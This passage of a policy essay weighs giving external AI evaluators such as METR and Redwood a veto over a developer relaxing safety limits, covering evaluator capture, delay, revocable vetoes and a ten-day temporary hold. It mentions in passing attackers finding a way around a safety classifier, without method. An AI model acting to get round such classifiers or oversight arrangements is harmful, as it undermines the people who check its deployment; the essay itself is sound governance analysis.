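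A developer could also capture an evaluator that holds a veto. Blocking a major launch could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would have a strong reason to choose a sympathetic evaluator and keep it sympathetic. METR and Redwood already took developers' willingness to cooperate in the future into account when they were only writing a report. With a veto, the developer would have more to lose and would still decide which evaluators to invite. This argument is weaker if a government or an independent fund appoints the evaluator.

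Giving an evaluator a veto can also cause delay. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and in the Hugging Face investigation it and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An evaluator short of time would be tempted to refuse whatever it had not checked. Delay can endanger outsiders. If attackers discovered a way around the classifier, the developer might want to block many more requests immediately until it found a fix. That would relax B, the limit on refusing defenders, so a veto over every relaxation would delay a change that protects people.

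A company that voluntarily gives an evaluator a veto can take it back, most easily when the evaluator is about to use it. A lasting veto would need a law, or at least a contract that someone other than the company could enforce.

A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. The evaluator could suspend a relaxation for, say, ten days while the board examined the evidence and recorded its reasons for allowing or refusing it. The board would remain responsible, and the company would gain less by capturing an evaluator who could only postpone a launch. Emergency changes that reduced the danger to outsiders could go ahead immediately and be reviewed afterwards. The evaluator would have to judge which changes qualified, because a launch team could describe almost any relaxation as an emergency.
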